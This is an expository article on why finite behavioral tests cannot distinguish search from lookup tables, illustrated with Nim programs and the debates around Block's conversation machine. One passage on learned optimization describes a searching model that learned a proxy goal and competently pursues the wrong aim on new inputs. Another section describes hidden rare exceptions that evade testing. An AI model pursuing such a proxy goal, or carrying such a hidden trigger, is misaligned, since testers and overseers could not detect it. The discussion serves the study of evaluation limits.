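# Why finite behavioral tests cannot separate search from a large enough lookup table

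## Search, lookup tables and what a test records

In behavioral testing, a tester gives a system inputs, records the outputs and draws conclusions from that record without examining the system's internals. Much of the testing of artificial intelligence works this way. Researchers would like to learn from such tests whether a system finds its answers by search, comparing possible courses of action while it runs, or retrieves answers that a programmer or a training process stored in advance. According to a simple argument, no such record can settle the question, because a large enough store of ready answers could have produced the same outputs. Replies to the argument are based on the size of the store, success on unfamiliar inputs, simplicity, or direct inspection of the system's internals.

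### Functions and algorithms

A function is a pairing of inputs with outputs. An algorithm is a procedure that produces the pairing, and many algorithms can produce the same function. Russell and Norvig (1995) explain the difference with a calculator's square-root key in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook on artificial intelligence. One can write the function as a very long table that pairs 1.0 with 1.000000000000000, 1.1 with 1.048808848170152, and so on. One can also write a short program that starts with a guess of 1 and corrects it by Newton's method until its square is close enough to the number on the display. A person who only presses keys sees the same digits either way.

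The procedures can differ enormously in how much computation they need. Doubrovinski (2025), in *A metric on programs computing the same function*, gives the example of a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point of a network. A good algorithm finds it quickly, while a brute-force program finds the same tree by checking every possibility.

Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue in *When are two algorithms the same?* that there is no precise answer to how different two programs must be to count as different algorithms. For example, Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers can use division or repeated subtraction, and reasonable people disagree about whether these are one algorithm or two. Doubrovinski proposes measuring the distance between programs instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. Such borderline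 cases matter little here, because a table of square roots and Newton's method are clearly different.

### Search, tables and rules

Here, search means generating candidate actions or plans at run time, evaluating them against a goal, and choosing among them. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) define an optimizer in nearly the same way, as a system that looks through a space of possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. They add that this is a property of the system's internal structure, not of its input-output behavior. For example, a bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle, but the person who designed the cap did the searching.

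In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, johnswentworth (2022) gives a broader, rival definition of search. He calls listing and scoring actions "brute-force search" and reserves "search process" for a component that takes in a goal, from a fairly broad range of goals, and returns a plan for it. A component that reached good plans without listing candidates would qualify, but a program that lists candidates for one built-in goal might not. Under both definitions, whether a system searches depends on what happens inside it. johnswentworth is looking for a proof that certain systems must contain such a component, and he says in advance that proving only behavioral equivalence earns no credit.

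A lookup table is a store with a separate entry for each input it can answer. Russell and Norvig describe an agent that keeps a list of everything it has observed so far and looks up the entry for that exact list. A heuristic is a stored rule that covers many inputs and gives an answer without comparing candidates. Russell and Norvig give the example of a driver who brakes whenever the car in front is braking. That one rule covers a vast number of camera images, each of which would need its own entry in a table. A closed-form rule is a short formula that gives the right answer for every input without search or a table.

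### Three programs for one game

Nim is small enough to illustrate all of these. Two players start with some heaps of counters and take turns removing one or more counters from any one heap. Whoever takes the last counter wins. In *Nim, A Game with a Complete Mathematical Theory*, Bouton (1901) named the game and proved how to win it. With three heaps of 0 to 7 counters each, there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 positions, including the one with no counters left.

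Suppose a programmer wants three programs that all return the same move for any given position. Playing perfectly does not guarantee this, because a position can have several winning moves. Bouton noticed that a player can often win by drawing from any one of the three piles. Of the 512 positions, 336 have exactly one winning move and 112 have three, one in each heap. The other 64 have none, so perfect play does not determine a move in them. The programmer therefore adds a convention. If there are several winning moves, the programs choose the one in the earliest heap. If every move loses, they take one counter from the first heap that is not empty, and if the table is empty, they return "no move". No heap has more than one winning move, so the convention gives a single answer for every position.

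The first program searches the full game tree, the branching set of all possible continuations. It goes through the heaps in order and tries removing one counter, then two, and so on. It runs the same procedure on each resulting position to determine whether the opponent, who must now move, has lost. The recursion ends at the empty table, which counts as lost for the player to move because the other player has just taken the last counter.

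In the position 0, 1, 2, removing the single counter from the second heap leaves 0, 0, 2, and the opponent wins by taking both counters. Removing one counter from the third heap leaves 0, 1, 1. The opponent must then take one of the two remaining counters, and the program takes the other and wins. So the program returns "third heap, one counter".

The tree grows quickly. In *Number of paths of a chess Rook in a cube*, Erickson (2008) counts the ways a rook can travel from one corner of a cube to the opposite corner. A rook's step changes one coordinate by any amount, just as a move in Nim lowers one heap by any amount, so his figure for a cube with eight cells on each side, 75,059,524,392, is also the number of complete games that can follow from 7, 7, 7. The program stops at the first winning move it finds, so it follows only part of this tree, but it reaches the same few hundred positions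 again and again.

The second program is a table with 512 entries, one for each position. Each entry holds either a move, which is a heap and a number of counters to take from it, or "no move". There are 3 × 7 = 21 possible moves and so 22 possible answers, which fit in five bits. The whole table takes roughly 2,560 bits, or 320 bytes. The programmer can fill it by running the first program once on each position and copying down the results. The first program compares moves while the table is being made, but during play the second program only looks up the right row.

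The third program uses the exclusive-or of the heap sizes. To compute it, write the numbers in binary, one under another, and put a 1 under each column that has an odd number of 1s and a 0 under each of the others. For the position 5, 6, 7:

```
5              1 0 1
6              1 1 0
7              1 1 1
exclusive-or   1 0 0
```

The result is 100, or 4. The program takes the exclusive-or of each heap with this result, in order, and stops at the first heap for which the answer is smaller than the heap. For the first heap, 101 and 100 give 001, so the program takes four counters, reducing the heap from 5 to 1. That leaves heaps of 1, 6 and 7, and every column of their binary forms has an even number of 1s. Bouton called such a position a safe combination. He proved that a player who faces one cannot leave another, and that the opponent can restore a safe combination after any move the player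 makes. Reducing the second heap from 6 to 2 or the third from 7 to 3 would also have left a safe combination, but the program uses the first heap that works.

The check that the new number is smaller rules out some heaps in other positions. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5, the exclusive-or is 2, and the second and third heaps would have to grow to 6 and 7, which the rules forbid. The only winning move is to reduce the first heap from 3 to 1. When the exclusive-or is zero, the position is already lost and no heap passes the check, so the program takes one counter from the first non-empty heap.

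All three programs return the same move in all 512 positions, but the third neither searches nor stores positions. It runs through the heaps only to find where the formula gives a legal move, and it never considers a position that might follow or scores one move against another. Showing that a Nim player is not a table therefore does not show that it searches. Hubinger and colleagues similarly remark that simple rules play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so training need not produce a system that searches.

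Nim also has heuristics, such as "if two heaps are equal and the third is not empty, take the whole third heap". This one gives a winning move in 154 of the 512 positions and no answer in the rest. The exclusive-or rule covers every position and is never wrong.

### What the record contains

A finite record is the complete list of inputs given and outputs received in a test. Russell and Norvig point out that a tester can, in principle, discover the function an agent computes by trying every possible sequence of inputs. This is impractical for most systems, but for Nim the full record takes only 512 lines. The three programs produce the same 512 lines, so a tester who knows the function completely still cannot tell which program is running.

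In statistics, an explanation is identifiable if the available data, together with stated assumptions, exclude every other explanation. The full Nim record identifies the function but not the algorithm, and a general proof shows that no finite record can identify the algorithm. Most of the disagreement is about which assumptions a tester may add. A tester who knew that the program fits into 1,000 bits could eliminate the 2,560-bit table, but could not tell whether the program uses the rule or the search.

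The record does not include running time, though a tester could measure it separately. A slow reply would be some evidence of search, but a programmer can make the exclusive-or program wait any length of time before it returns its move.

The size of a program has its own measure. Description length is the number of bits needed to write down a program together with its stored data. It comes from a method of choosing between hypotheses that *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* sets out in its simplest form. For each hypothesis H about some data D, add two lengths,

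L(H) + L(D|H),

and prefer the hypothesis with the smallest sum. The first term is the number of bits that describe the hypothesis, and the second is the number of bits that describe the data once one has the hypothesis in hand. Each Nim program reproduces the record exactly, so given the positions and the program, nothing about the moves remains to be described. The second term is zero for all three, and the comparison comes down to L(H). The 2,560 bits of the table fall under that first term, since they are part of the program's stored data.

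For the search and the rule, L(H) is the length of a few lines of code, which depends on the programming language. The dependence on such choices is worse for neural networks. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) notes that writing down a network's parameters in this way requires first rounding them to some precision, and that the choice of precision affects the trade-off between the two terms.

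A learning system's training distribution is the range of inputs it learned from, with their frequencies. If a program learned Nim only from games that began at 3, 4, 5, it can have encountered at most 4 × 5 × 6 = 120 of the 512 positions, because heaps never grow, and it will have encountered some of those far more often than others. Hubinger and colleagues use an invented example to show what such a limit can hide. An agent learns to find the door in a maze, and every door in training happens to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" then produce the same behavior throughout training. They produce different behavior only in a maze with a blue door and some other red object.

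### Why the difference matters in practice

The Nim search defines its goal in a single line, which counts a position with no counters as lost for the player to move. Reversing that line makes the program play perfectly the version of the game in which whoever takes the last counter loses. Bouton also worked out the theory of this version. The correct move differs only where the old strategy would leave nothing but heaps of one counter. This makes 72 of the lookup table's 512 entries wrong, those for positions with exactly one heap of two or more counters. Someone has to rewrite those entries, and the exclusive-or program needs an extra clause for the same positions. All three programs had identical test records for the original game, so the records could not show that the search would be easier to adapt.

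Russell and Norvig make the same comparison with an automated taxi. A taxi that chooses its actions by predicting their results needs only a new destination to plan a new route. If it starts to rain, the taxi can update its estimate of how well its brakes will work, and every decision that depends on the brakes changes accordingly. If the taxi runs on stored rules, the designer must replace the rules about where to turn for a new destination and rewrite many others for the rain.

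If the rules of Nim never changed, this would matter little, because the tester has already seen every answer the program can give. But nobody can put every question to a language model. Suppose that one language model composes an answer by forming several plans, estimating how well each would serve some goal, and writing out the best, while another relies on stored habits of response. Their answers to the questions in a test may be identical. If an operator then gives them a new goal, or a question arises in circumstances that no tester thought of, the first model evaluates its plans afresh and may do something unlike any of its past answers. Hubinger and colleagues expect that a learned system that searches can adjust to a new situation at once, whereas one without search has to wait for further training to change it. That is an advantage if the model has the intended goal, but if it learned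 to "reach something red" instead, the same ability lets it pursue the wrong goal competently. The model with stored habits can also go wrong on new questions, though there is less reason to expect its errors to serve a single aim.

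## The view that no finite record can decide

The argument that a test record cannot reveal search rests on two assumptions: the record is finite, and a programmer may build a table as large as the record requires. Suppose a tester has given a system k different inputs and written down the outputs:

(x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂), …, (xₖ, yₖ).

A programmer who receives this list can write a program T with one entry for each line. If an input matches some stored xᵢ, T returns yᵢ. Otherwise it returns a fixed default answer. T's record on this test would be identical to the original system's, however that system reached its outputs. Even if the system compared a billion plans before each answer, T needs only k entries to match it. Since a table could have produced the same record, the tester cannot deduce from the record alone that the system searched.

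Suppose a tester tries 100 of the 512 positions in Nim. A table with those 100 entries, and "no move" for everything else, passes the test. Each of the 412 untested positions could have any of 22 answers, so 22⁴¹², or about 10⁵⁵³, different functions fit the record.

A search program can also reproduce the answers in T. It goes through every possible answer, scores the one in T's entry 1 and all others 0, and returns the answer with the highest score. This program meets the literal definition of search, although its goal is little more than the table in another form. Even a record of terrible Nim play cannot rule out search, since the program might be searching for losing moves.

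### Follow-up questions and response times

Good examiners choose each question based on the previous answers. They may also ask the same question twice, and a system with a memory may answer it differently the second time. The programmer can handle both by indexing the table on the whole conversation so far. The third answer is then stored under the first question, first answer, second question, second answer and third question, in that order.

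Suppose the tester repeats the examination with this table in place of the original system. The first question is the same, so the table gives the same first answer. A tester who follows the same method then asks the same second question, and the table has an entry for the conversation up to that point, so the second answer also matches. The same reasoning applies to every later answer. If the tester picks questions by tossing coins, the argument holds for any given series of tosses.

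This table comes from a finished conversation, and a different question would expose it. A programmer who wants to pass an examination that has not yet taken place must prepare for every question the tester might ask. If there are m possible questions at each turn and the examination lasts t turns, the table needs

m + m² + … + mᵗ

entries. The system's own answers add nothing to this count, because the earlier questions determine them. With ten possible questions and three turns, the table has 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 entries. The number grows very fast, but it is finite for any limit on the length of the questions and the number of turns. For every such limit, some table passes every possible examination within it.

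If the tester adds a third column to the record for response times, the programmer can store a delay with each answer in the table. The program looks up the answer, waits until the delay has passed and then replies. Ten bits can hold any delay from 0 to 1,023 milliseconds, so delays for all 512 Nim positions would add 5,120 bits to the 2,560-bit table, for a total of 960 bytes. The program can imitate any delay longer than its own lookup time. To imitate a quicker system, it would need faster hardware.

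### When more tests would help

Testers often respond by proposing more tests. Whether these would help depends on how much of the function the testers have already seen.

If a system accepts an unlimited range of inputs, a finite record does not determine even which function it computes. In Nim with heaps of any size, for example, every finite record omits infinitely many positions. A tester can expose any finite table by asking about a position it lacks, but a slightly larger table can always reproduce the longer record.

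Even an endless supply of examples is not always enough to find a program that computes a function. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) cites a theorem that E. M. Gold proved in 1967. Gold's learner receives one input-output example after another and may change its guess each time. It succeeds if it eventually settles on a program that computes the function. Gold proved that no learning algorithm can succeed for every computable function, even if it may choose the inputs itself. The learner may settle on any program that computes the function, so its task is easier than that of a tester who wants to know which program is running.

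In the game with at most seven counters in each heap, the full record determines the function only if the program's answer depends only on the position. A program that counts its questions could answer the first 512 correctly and get the 513th wrong. The tester would then need a record of every possible sequence of questions, which is a much larger set.

Finally, two systems may give the same output for every possible input. The Nim search and the exclusive-or rule do so for heaps of every size, if both follow the same convention. A tester with infinite time could rule out every finite table, because each lacks entries for some inputs, but would find no difference between the search and the rule.

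### Block's conversation machine

The best-known machine of this kind comes from the philosopher Ned Block's paper on intelligence, *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block considers the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person for a fixed time and tries to tell which is which. He improves the behaviorist definition of intelligence that the test suggests by dropping the judge, who might be gullible or prejudiced. His version defines conversational intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He then describes a machine that has this capacity and, in his view, no intelligence.

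The machine depends on a one-hour limit on the conversation. A typist can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite, though enormous. A large team of programmers lists them all and keeps those in which one party's contributions make sense. To keep the personality consistent, the programmers might answer as Block's Aunt Bertha would. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge replies with C, the machine finds those that begin with A, B, C and types the fourth sentence of one of them.

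In a second version, the programmers store a single tree with one reply for each possible conversation so far. This tree is the table indexed by history. Block calls the first version a string-searcher and the second a tree-searcher, but both search only for a matching entry. They don't compare possible replies during the conversation, so they are lookup tables in the sense used here.

Block says that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that all the intelligence it displays belongs to its programmers. He takes this to establish what he calls psychologism, the view that whether behavior is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. On his view, that processing need not resemble a human's, so Martians who behaved as we do could be intelligent even if their minds worked quite differently. He claims only that at least one kind of processing, retrieving stored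 conversations, is not intelligent. He thinks the same machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident, rather than people, had produced it.

He extends the argument from typed conversation to behavior in general. If a creature's eyes delivered pictures made of a finite number of black and white dots, it could receive only finitely many sequences of pictures in a given time. Programmers could in principle store a response to each sequence in a table, and a robot using that table would have every behavioral capacity of a person.

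One objection is that the machine passes only because the test has a fixed length. Block replies that people have a limit too, because they die, and that programmers could prepare a machine for a test of any given length. A critic may answer that a person with unlimited memory and patience could continue forever, whereas the table must run out. Block accepts that this is probably true. But he says that to describe such a person, the critic has to separate memory and motivation from the mechanisms that produce language. That requires a theory about internal mechanisms, which behaviorists wanted to avoid. Block makes the same reply in his later essay *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*.

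*The Turing Test*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes two ways to resist Block's conclusion. One can deny that the machine is logically possible, or say that it is intelligent because it processes information, even if inefficiently. Neither objection affects the Nim programs, because they can clearly exist and the claim that their records are identical doesn't depend on whether either program is intelligent.

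In *Behaviorism and Psychologism* (2005), Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees with Block that the machine lacks intelligence, but he argues that this is because of its linguistic behavior, not its internal processes as Block holds. On his view, Block's example even supports a version of behaviorism.

Block himself considers one possible fault in the machine's behavior, which is that it cannot discuss this week's news if the programmers finished their work last year. He answers that a castaway who had heard nothing for 25 years could not discuss it either, and would still be intelligent. A defender of Ben-Yami would need a fault that no intelligent person could share. Even if Ben-Yami is right and a judge has some behavioral reason to call the conversation machine unintelligent, the argument about search still holds, because the search and the table for Nim always give the same answers.

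Block accepts that his machine may be too large to build, but he is attacking a definition of intelligence, which a single possible counterexample can refute. Testers, however, usually want to know which kind of program is likely to be inside a machine that somebody has built. The table argument shows that the record does not guarantee search, but it does not show that a table is as likely as search.

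### Small programs with rare exceptions

Ruling out enormous tables would not solve the problem, because very small programs can also defeat a finite test. Suppose each input is a string of n bits, so there are 2ⁿ possible inputs. One program returns 0 for every input. Another returns 1 for a single secret input and 0 for all the others. The second program needs to store only the n bits of the secret input and an instruction to compare them with the tester's input.

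If q different inputs all return 0, the exception could still be at any of the other 2ⁿ − q inputs, or there may be none. Choosing questions based on earlier answers does not help, because every answer is 0 until the tester finds the exception. To be certain that there is no exception, the tester has to try all 2ⁿ inputs. For n = 64, this would take about 585 years at a billion questions a second. A tester who tried a billion random inputs would have about one chance in 18 billion of finding the exception.

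A programmer can add such an exception to any program. In Nim, the exclusive-or program could have one more line that tells it to take one counter from the third heap when the heaps are 5, 6 and 7. This leaves 5, 6 and 6, and the opponent can then win by taking the whole first heap. A tester who tried the other 511 positions would find nothing wrong. Similarly, a system could return a stored answer to one question and search in every other case.

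Papazov and colleagues constructed a more natural example while training neural networks to do arithmetic. Their networks learn to imitate a controller, a device with a fixed number of internal states that moves around an unlimited grid of squares. At each step it reads the symbol in one square, writes a symbol there and either moves or stops. The controller for adding binary numbers has 11 states. It begins by moving right along the first number, one digit at a time, until it reaches the plus sign.

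The rival controller has 14 states. It uses the extra three to count the digits of the first number, and stops if it reaches a fourth. If the first number has at most three digits, the rival does exactly what the expert does at every step, however long the second number is. There are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 strings of one to three binary digits, which make 14 × 14 = 196 pairs. The two controllers agree on every pair, but they differ on 1111 + 1. The expert leaves 10000 on the grid, while the rival stops at the fourth digit and leaves the sum as it was.

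Papazov and colleagues did the same for multiplication, where a faulty controller with 38 states matches the 32-state expert until the first number has six digits. In both cases, a complete record of all the short problems fails to separate the correct method from the faulty one, even though it shows every symbol the controller reads or writes and every movement it makes, not just the questions and final answers.

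In practice, training usually avoided these faulty rules. Papazov and colleagues trained networks large enough to represent them, using examples with at most three digits for addition and five for multiplication. For each task, five of the six configurations passed every test up to the longest lengths tried, 5,000 digits for addition and 1,000 for multiplication. Something about the training favored rules that keep working on longer numbers, though Papazov and colleagues leave open what it is and how reliable it is. The faulty controllers are consistent with the record, but training may tend to produce quite different ones.

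Rare failures also occur without anyone planting them. As Papazov and colleagues recount, the Neural GPU of 2015 handled random binary arithmetic problems a hundred times longer than those in its training, but later tests found failures on problems with long carries. When both numbers are random, a carry almost never runs through hundreds of digits, so random tests were unlikely to reveal the fault.

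### Machines with a known number of states

In 1956, Edward Moore proved that no finite series of observed inputs and outputs can identify a finite-state machine among all finite-state machines. Each machine has a fixed number of internal states. In the version used here, the current state and the next input determine the machine's output and its next state.

The faulty adding controller suggests how to prove this. Suppose a tester has given a machine k inputs in a row. We can build a new machine from k copies of the original's states. It moves to the next copy after each input but otherwise imitates the original. After the last copy, it gives a different output. The two machines therefore give the same outputs throughout the test and differ at the next step. The new machine needs about k times as many states because it has to count the inputs.

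A tester may be able to avoid this problem if they know that the machine has only a few states, because such a machine cannot count very far. A machine with one button, one lamp and at most three states must return to an earlier state by the fourth press, and from there it repeats itself. If the lamp has stayed off for three presses, it will never light. Without a known limit on the number of states, no number of presses would justify that conclusion.

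The same holds for machines with more than one kind of input. If two machines with at most N states each ever behave differently, some sequence of at most 2N − 1 inputs shows the difference. The proof starts with the states of both machines, at most 2N in total, in one group. The first round separates states that respond differently to a single input, the second separates those that respond differently to some sequence of two inputs, and so on. Each round either creates at least one new group or changes nothing.

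If a round changes nothing, later rounds can't change anything, because after its first input, a longer sequence would have to distinguish states that shorter sequences failed to separate. There can be at most 2N groups, so the separation is complete after at most 2N − 1 rounds. A tester who can return the machine to its starting state and try every sequence of that length can therefore identify its function. With two possible inputs and a limit of ten states, this takes 2¹⁹ = 524,288 sequences of 19 inputs.

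Every finite record also fits a machine with more states, so the limit on states has to come from outside the record, for example from the machine's design. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Automata, experiments with*, no algorithm can decipher every machine of this type when the number of states is unknown, although a large proportion can be deciphered.

A limit on the controller's states is less useful if the system also has unlimited storage. The adding controllers have only 11 and 14 states, but they can write any amount on the grid, and what they read next depends on what they have written. Papazov and colleagues prove that no algorithm can calculate, for every pair of such controllers, an input length beyond which further testing is unnecessary. Such a length always exists, because if two controllers ever differ, they first do so on an input of some finite length,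 and if they never differ, any length will do. But an algorithm that calculated it for every pair would also solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, and no algorithm can do that.

Even with a limit on the number of states and no extra storage, the test identifies only the function the machine computes. Two machines can respond identically to every sequence of inputs even if one has duplicates of some states. The separation procedure leaves those duplicates in the same group.

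## The view that a limit on size rules tables out

In the table argument, the programmer can build a store of any size, but a real system has to fit on a disk, or at least inside the universe. If a test covers more questions than the system could have stored answers to, the system must be doing something other than looking them up. To use this reply, we need to know the size of the system, which the record does not contain, and the size of the smallest table that could pass.

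### How long a table could keep up a conversation

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, makes this argument against Block's conversation machine. He grants that the machine is logically possible, so no conversation can strictly prove that a judge is not talking to one. But he argues that conversations of less than a minute are enough to rule it out if the judge accepts a tiny, calculable risk of error and a weak assumption about physics.

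If the judge picks the questions at random after the programmer has finished, the table has to cover a large share of everything the judge might have asked. Shieber counts a system as competent if it gives sensible answers to at least half of all possible inputs, and has the judge pass any system that gives sensible answers to 75 percent of a random sample. He calculates that the chance of an incompetent system passing a test of k inputs is below e^(−k/16). That bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 inputs and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000.

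The table therefore has to cover about half of the possible inputs, and their number grows exponentially with their length. English carries roughly one bit of information per character, so there are effectively 2ⁿ different inputs of n characters. Shieber bounds the available storage by assuming one bit in every cube with sides of 10⁻³⁵ meters, because storing anything more finely would take so much energy that the region would collapse into a black hole. The part of the universe that could have affected us since the Big Bang then holds at most 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which he rounds up to 10²⁰⁰. The base-2 logarithm of 10²⁰⁰ is about 670 by his rounding, so the table can't cover inputs longer than about 670 characters, or 140 words. Even if the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, inputs of 800 words would be too long for the table.

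This is consistent with the argument about finite records, because Shieber relies on the programmer not knowing the questions in advance, a fact missing from the record. He compares the test to an interactive proof, a method from computer science in which a prover convinces a verifier by answering random questions. For example, a prover may claim that two large networks have different structures. The verifier secretly picks one, shuffles the labels on its points and asks which network the shuffled version came from. If the structures were the same, the prover could only guess, and would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right ten times in a row.

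The written record of such a proof gives no evidence to anyone else, since the verifier could have made it up or told the prover what to expect. Shieber notes that the same is true of a Turing test. The test gives good evidence against a table to a judge who chose the questions privately, but not to a stranger who reads the transcript.

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, recalculates the limit. If a table has room for S bits and the judge speaks 200 words a minute at five bits a word, the table runs out after

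t = log₂(S) / 16.7 seconds.

Doubling the storage adds only 0.06 seconds. The new calculation also accounts for the time needed to communicate with the storage. Light from the far side of the universe would take billions of years to arrive, so useful storage can be no farther away than light can travel during the test. With this limit, the calculation no longer depends on the age of the universe, which Shieber regards as the last assumption that did not follow from the laws of physics.

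| Where the table is, and how densely it stores bits | Longest test |
|---|---|
| Anywhere in the universe, one bit per smallest cube | 36.6 seconds |
| The same, in a universe ten times older | 37.2 seconds |
| Close enough for a signal to arrive during the test | 27.1 seconds |
| The same, with storage limited by surface area, as work on quantum gravity suggests | 18.1 seconds |
| Within a radius of one mile, one bit per smallest cube | 23.1 seconds |
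| Within a radius of one mile, a trillion bits per cubic centimeter | 5.6 seconds |

In a blog post, *…“blockhead” argument…*, Shieber gives the result as "no more than a few seconds". Only the last row comes close to that, and its storage density is an engineering estimate rather than a physical limit. The formula also assumes that the judge speaks for the whole test. The machine's replies take time without adding branches to the table, so if the judge speaks for half of the conversation, all of these times double. Even a limit of one minute would be far too short for Block's machine to be possible.

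The assumption about the questions matters more. If a judge always chooses from the same ten questions, a table covering a ten-turn conversation needs 11,111,111,110 entries. At 100 bytes a reply, the table takes up about 1.1 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk regardless of the judge's talking speed.

### Shortcuts and unrolled programs

McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, counts the entries of a table for an hour of typed conversation. If each message from the judge can have up to 500 characters, there are about 7 × 10⁹⁸⁸ possible messages. McDermott then restricts the judge to messages of at most 85 words, mostly from a list of the 10,000 commonest, and still finds about 10³⁶⁷. The observable universe contains only about 10¹⁸⁵ of Shieber's smallest cubes, so there isn't room for the replies to a single turn. For 50 exchanges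 he gives a total of about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ entries. (Multiplying his own figures gives 10¹⁸³⁵⁰, but the difference hardly matters here.)

Block suggested that programmers might find tricks to shrink the table, and McDermott considers one. Suppose the judge says, "My name is Pradeep," and later asks for the name. A pure table needs a separate branch for Pradeep, Fred, Michio and every other name. A program that stores the name needs only one branch, because it can insert whatever name the judge gave. But that program no longer has a separate entry for each conversation. McDermott requires anyone who appeals to a table to keep the whole table, since a program with enough of these tricks is an ordinary program. He thinks nobody has shown how to make the table much smaller without solving the hard problems of language and knowledge that it was supposed to avoid.

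A large number of possible conversations does not by itself require a large machine. A machine needs only about 58,000 bits, or seven kilobytes, to keep track of which of 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ states it is in. Nearly all of the table's size comes from storing what to do in each state separately. A small program can pass through as many states by computing the next step from its current state, so a limit on size does not exclude such a program.

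McDermott also disputes Block's claim that the table would be unintelligent. He starts with a hypothetical program that accurately models a person's mind. Compilers, which translate programs into a form that machines can run, sometimes "unroll" a loop by writing out its repetitions as separate instructions. For a conversation of fixed length, one could keep unrolling the program until only a list of inputs and replies remained. Each step preserves the program's behavior, and McDermott sees no step at which its intelligence could disappear. Whether or not he is right about intelligence, the finished table, like the Nim table, does not search while it is being used.

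### A minimum size in bits

Testers usually deal with programs much smaller than the universe. In the 2025 forum post *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, Harwood asks how many correct answers it takes to rule out a table when the tester knows the program's length. He defines a lookup table as a program that stores a representation of every input and output and searches the list for a match, so a table for N tested pairs has 2N entries.

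The table need not store the entries in full, because the program can give each a short code word and translate it when necessary. Suppose the i-th distinct entry occurs cᵢ times and has a code word of ℓᵢ bits. The length of the table is then

L = c₁ℓ₁ + c₂ℓ₂ + …

The program must be able to tell where one code word stops and the next begins. This is possible only if the lengths satisfy the Kraft–McMillan inequality,

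2^(−ℓ₁) + 2^(−ℓ₂) + … ≤ 1.

The inequality works like a budget. A one-bit code word uses half of it and a two-bit word a quarter, so the program cannot give every entry a short code. L is smallest when the whole budget goes to the entries in proportion to how often they occur, so that 2^(−ℓᵢ) = cᵢ/2N and ℓᵢ = log₂(2N/cᵢ). If every entry is different, each cᵢ is 1 and the minimum is

L = 2N log₂(2N).

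Harwood's example is a program that seems to add a thousand zeros to the end of any string. Suppose the program is a million bits long and the tester chooses strings so that no input or output occurs twice. At N = 31,400, the formula gives slightly more than a million bits, so after about 31,400 correct answers the program cannot be a table of this kind. Repeated outputs have shorter code words, so Harwood advises testers to choose questions with varied answers.

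The minimum leaves out the instructions for searching the table and translating the code words, which can be much longer than the table itself. For 100 inputs and 100 outputs of a billion bits each, the formula gives only 1,529 bits. If those strings were random, the translating program would have to contain all 200 billion bits. Real tables of this kind are therefore larger than the minimum, so a tester who relies on it will not rule out a table that could fit within the size limit.

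### Tables that do not store the questions

The bound fails for tables that work differently, such as the Nim table. That table has 512 positions and 512 answers, so N is 512. Each position occurs once and would need a ten-bit code word, for a minimum of 5,120 bits before counting any answers. Yet the whole table takes only 2,560 bits, because it does not store the positions. The program turns the three heap sizes into a row number and goes straight to that row. A tester who knew that the program was 3,000 bits long would wrongly conclude from Harwood's formula that it couldn't be a table.

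An array like this needs a row for every possible input, which is practical for 512 positions but not for arbitrary sentences. A retrieval structure avoids this problem by using a row of cells, each with room for one answer. A fixed scrambling function assigns three cells to every possible question, and the program answers with the exclusive-or of their contents. The programmer fills the cells so that the program correctly answers every question on a chosen list. With a quarter more cells than listed questions, a suitable filling almost always exists. For any other question, the program returns whatever its three cells produce.

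Suppose half the answers on a yes-or-no test are "yes". Harwood's formula excludes a million-bit table after about 53,500 questions, but a retrieval structure of that size can hold the answers to 800,000. The structure is not a lookup table in the strictest sense, because no cell belongs to a single question, but it contains nothing about the subject of the questions except the answers the programmer put in.

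A reader raised a similar objection under the post, asking what happens if a program applies a hash function, which scrambles its input, before looking anything up. Harwood replied that he meant programs that are only tables. In his view, a program that uses less storage must contain something nontrivial about the function it computes. His example was a program that finds the last digit of a number and looks up the square of that digit. That reply works for the last digit, which determines the answer, but a hash function has no connection to the answers.

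The same reader suggested counting only the different outputs, and Harwood agreed that this count limits the use of tables anywhere in a program. The count is safe but weak, since a test with a million yes-or-no questions has only two different outputs. A more useful minimum counts the answers but not the questions. A table that keeps b bits for each of N answers needs at least N × b bits, which is exactly 2,560 bits for Nim. By this minimum, a million-bit table of five-bit moves can cover at most 200,000 positions. The formula assumes that the table stores each answer without using any pattern among them, because a program that uses such a pattern is already partly a rule.

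Even a sound bound leaves many possibilities open. One reader described a program that can check an answer but has no method of finding one, so it tries every possible answer in turn. This program searches, and it can be very short. Harwood's bound does not distinguish it from a direct formula, because neither stores the tested pairs. As Harwood says, the bound also does not show that the program computes the function the tester has in mind.

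### Counting how the size grows

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, looks at how a system's size changes as its range of questions grows. He divides the logarithm of the number of independent outputs N by the description length C:

I = log₂(N) / C.

Two outputs count as independent if knowing one does not shorten the description of the other. For a table with m entries of b bits each, the ratio is log₂(m)/(m × b), which shrinks toward zero as the table grows. Choi estimates that the school method of multiplication takes about 800 bits to describe, with 700 for the table of single-digit products and 100 for the rules about carrying. There are 10²ⁿ pairs of n-digit numbers, so the ratio is about 6.6n/800 and grows without limit as the numbers get longer. Choi says that a system "knows" a domain if its ratio grows in this way, and that a system merely memorizes if its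 description grows with the number of its outputs.

A circuit for adding n-bit numbers falls between the two. Doubling the length of the numbers about doubles the components it needs, so its ratio stays roughly constant. For numbers of any fixed length, the circuit and a general program for addition give the same answers, but Choi says only the program knows addition.

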